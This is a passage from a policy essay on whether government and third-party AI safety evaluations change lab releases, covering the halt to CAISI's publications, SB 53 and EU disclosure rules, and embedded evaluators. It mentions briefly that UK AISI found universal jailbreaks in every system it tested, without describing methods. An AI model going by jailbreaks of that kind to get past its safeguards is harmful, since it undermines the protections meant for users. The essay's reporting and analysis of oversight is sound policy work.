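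Others may have found nothing wrong, but that probably explains few tests of safeguards, because UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. In those cases the lab presumably learned of the weaknesses, whether or not it acted on them. UK AISI's director has written of dozens of vulnerabilities found at OpenAI and Anthropic, so there have almost certainly been more individual repairs than there are cases in the table, though many of those repairs could belong to the same two collaborations.

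An unreported test could also have changed a great deal, even a launch date.

The count therefore can't be used as a success rate. About one in twenty of CAISI's evaluations had an effect if the known cases are the only ones, but the public record is also compatible with all of them having had one. The known cases aren't a random sample either, since the labs chose which ones to write up. The count does show that people on both sides are arguing from very few examples.

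System cards can also mislead, because they contain only what the lab was willing and able to publish. Transformer reports that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. It takes this as a sign that the British institute is better at the work, which may be right, since by its figures UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. But CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, so it may have found just as much and been able to disclose less.

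SecureWorld argues that people should judge CAISI by whether its assessments change what labs release, rather than by how many models it has evaluated. That is the right standard, but no outsider can currently apply it. The institutes could help by publishing a few totals each year: how many tests led to a report of a flaw, how many of those flaws the lab fixed, and how many releases the lab delayed or restricted. They would not have to name a lab or describe an attack.

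### The halt to CAISI's publications

The US government, by contrast, has mostly moved toward publishing less. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The report, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the halt would last while the government carried out an executive order President Trump had signed a week earlier. CAISI would continue testing models internally.

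The Journal's sources gave only one specific reason, the implementation of the order, amid growing worry about models that can carry out cyberattacks. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together, but she did not explain why one of them had to stop publishing. Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies simply wanted more say over the testing of models. Both explanations may be true, because the order did give security agencies a larger role.

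CAISI had already removed its notice about the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The Journal reported that the White House had instructed it to do so. The notice contained the figure of more than 40 evaluations, which survives in copies elsewhere.

OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, took CAISI's side, speaking to officials about preserving the unit's power and publicly calling for it to have more resources. This fits the view that labs find CAISI useful, but labs may also prefer a civilian tester with no power over them to security officials who could slow a release.

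Two members of Congress objected in writing. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also drew attention to the executive order's classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, so the government could find something worrying about a model and not tell the lab that made it.

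Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for the specific justification for blocking the reports, removing the notice about the agreements and ousting two of CAISI's directors, though by his own account one of them, Chris Fall, had resigned. His main complaint was that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He asked for an answer by 1 September.

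Neither man asked what American labs had changed after CAISI tested their models. If the government had granted both requests in full, the public would have learned more about Chinese AI and perhaps nothing about private successes at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The halt was also incomplete. On 17 July CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which reports that the safeguards on this open-weight Chinese model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. Six days later CAISI and UK AISI published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared three weeks after Budd's letter, but nothing links the two. Officials may have objected mainly to publishing results on American models, or may have made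 exceptions.

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. It has also lost some of its independence. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce Department official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the unit. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

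On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), quotes two former officials who said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared the unit's findings could be softened to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the unit more influence and money. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

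The unit still publishes on how to test models, so "stopped publishing" is slightly too strong. On 24 November it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much extra ability a model gives its user. But a copy of its website from the same day still showed July's GLM-5.2 assessment under news and updates. The site, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six tasks for the unit, and publishing its evaluation results is not one of them.

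The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary testing framework that the executive order called for, but it did not release the document or the measures the framework would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

The halt probably removed little direct evidence of private successes, because CAISI had mostly left the labs to describe their own fixes. But it could end the kind of official confirmation that NIST gave in September 2025. If officials now discourage such statements, outsiders will have to rely on the lab's account of what an American government test achieved.

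### What disclosure rules would reveal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A lab could meet the last requirement by stating that UK AISI and Apollo Research had tested the model. The lab would not have to say what they advised or what it changed in response. Anthropic went further in May 2025, before the law existed, when it published Apollo's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4.

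SB 53 also lets a lab redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though the lab must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The law protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, so officials could learn of an overruled objection. The law doesn't similarly protect employees who go to the press, or outside evaluators.

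The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI would produce a fuller record, but mostly for regulators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code. Signatories promise to use independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They include any available evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and when they update their own report, they add a changelog explaining how and why it changed. The AI Office could then compare an evaluator's criticism with what the lab did afterwards.

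The public would see much less of this. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The changelog records only changes made after the first report, so it might never include a fault that a tester found in a snapshot and the lab fixed before release. It would be more useful for changes made after release, such as the one to Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

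Illinois will require audits from 2028, too late to help with most of the cases known so far. An audit compares what a company did with a set standard, so it would reveal how a lab handled private advice only if the standard required the lab to record the advice and its response, and if the public could read the auditor's findings. The draft federal Great American AI Act would make frontier companies hire a licensed auditor but, according to Transformer, would not force them to adopt the auditor's recommendations. Still, requiring companies to publish the recommendations and their responses would reveal a lot. OpenAI's list for gpt-oss shows that a lab can publish both.

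Voluntary commitments may reveal more about how labs make these decisions. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could compare a model before and after someone objected, and find out whether the team had already planned the fix. That kind of evidence would settle the doubts about Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, and might show whether anyone at OpenAI had to argue for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

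Access alone would not make any of this public. An evaluator who works at the lab every day depends on its goodwill even more than a visiting one does, and may know so many of its secrets that the lab insists on checking every sentence they publish. METR has published one report on frontier companies without giving them a right to approve it, so labs can accept such terms. The most useful term for making private successes known would let embedded evaluators publish, after a fixed delay, each recommendation and what the lab did about it.
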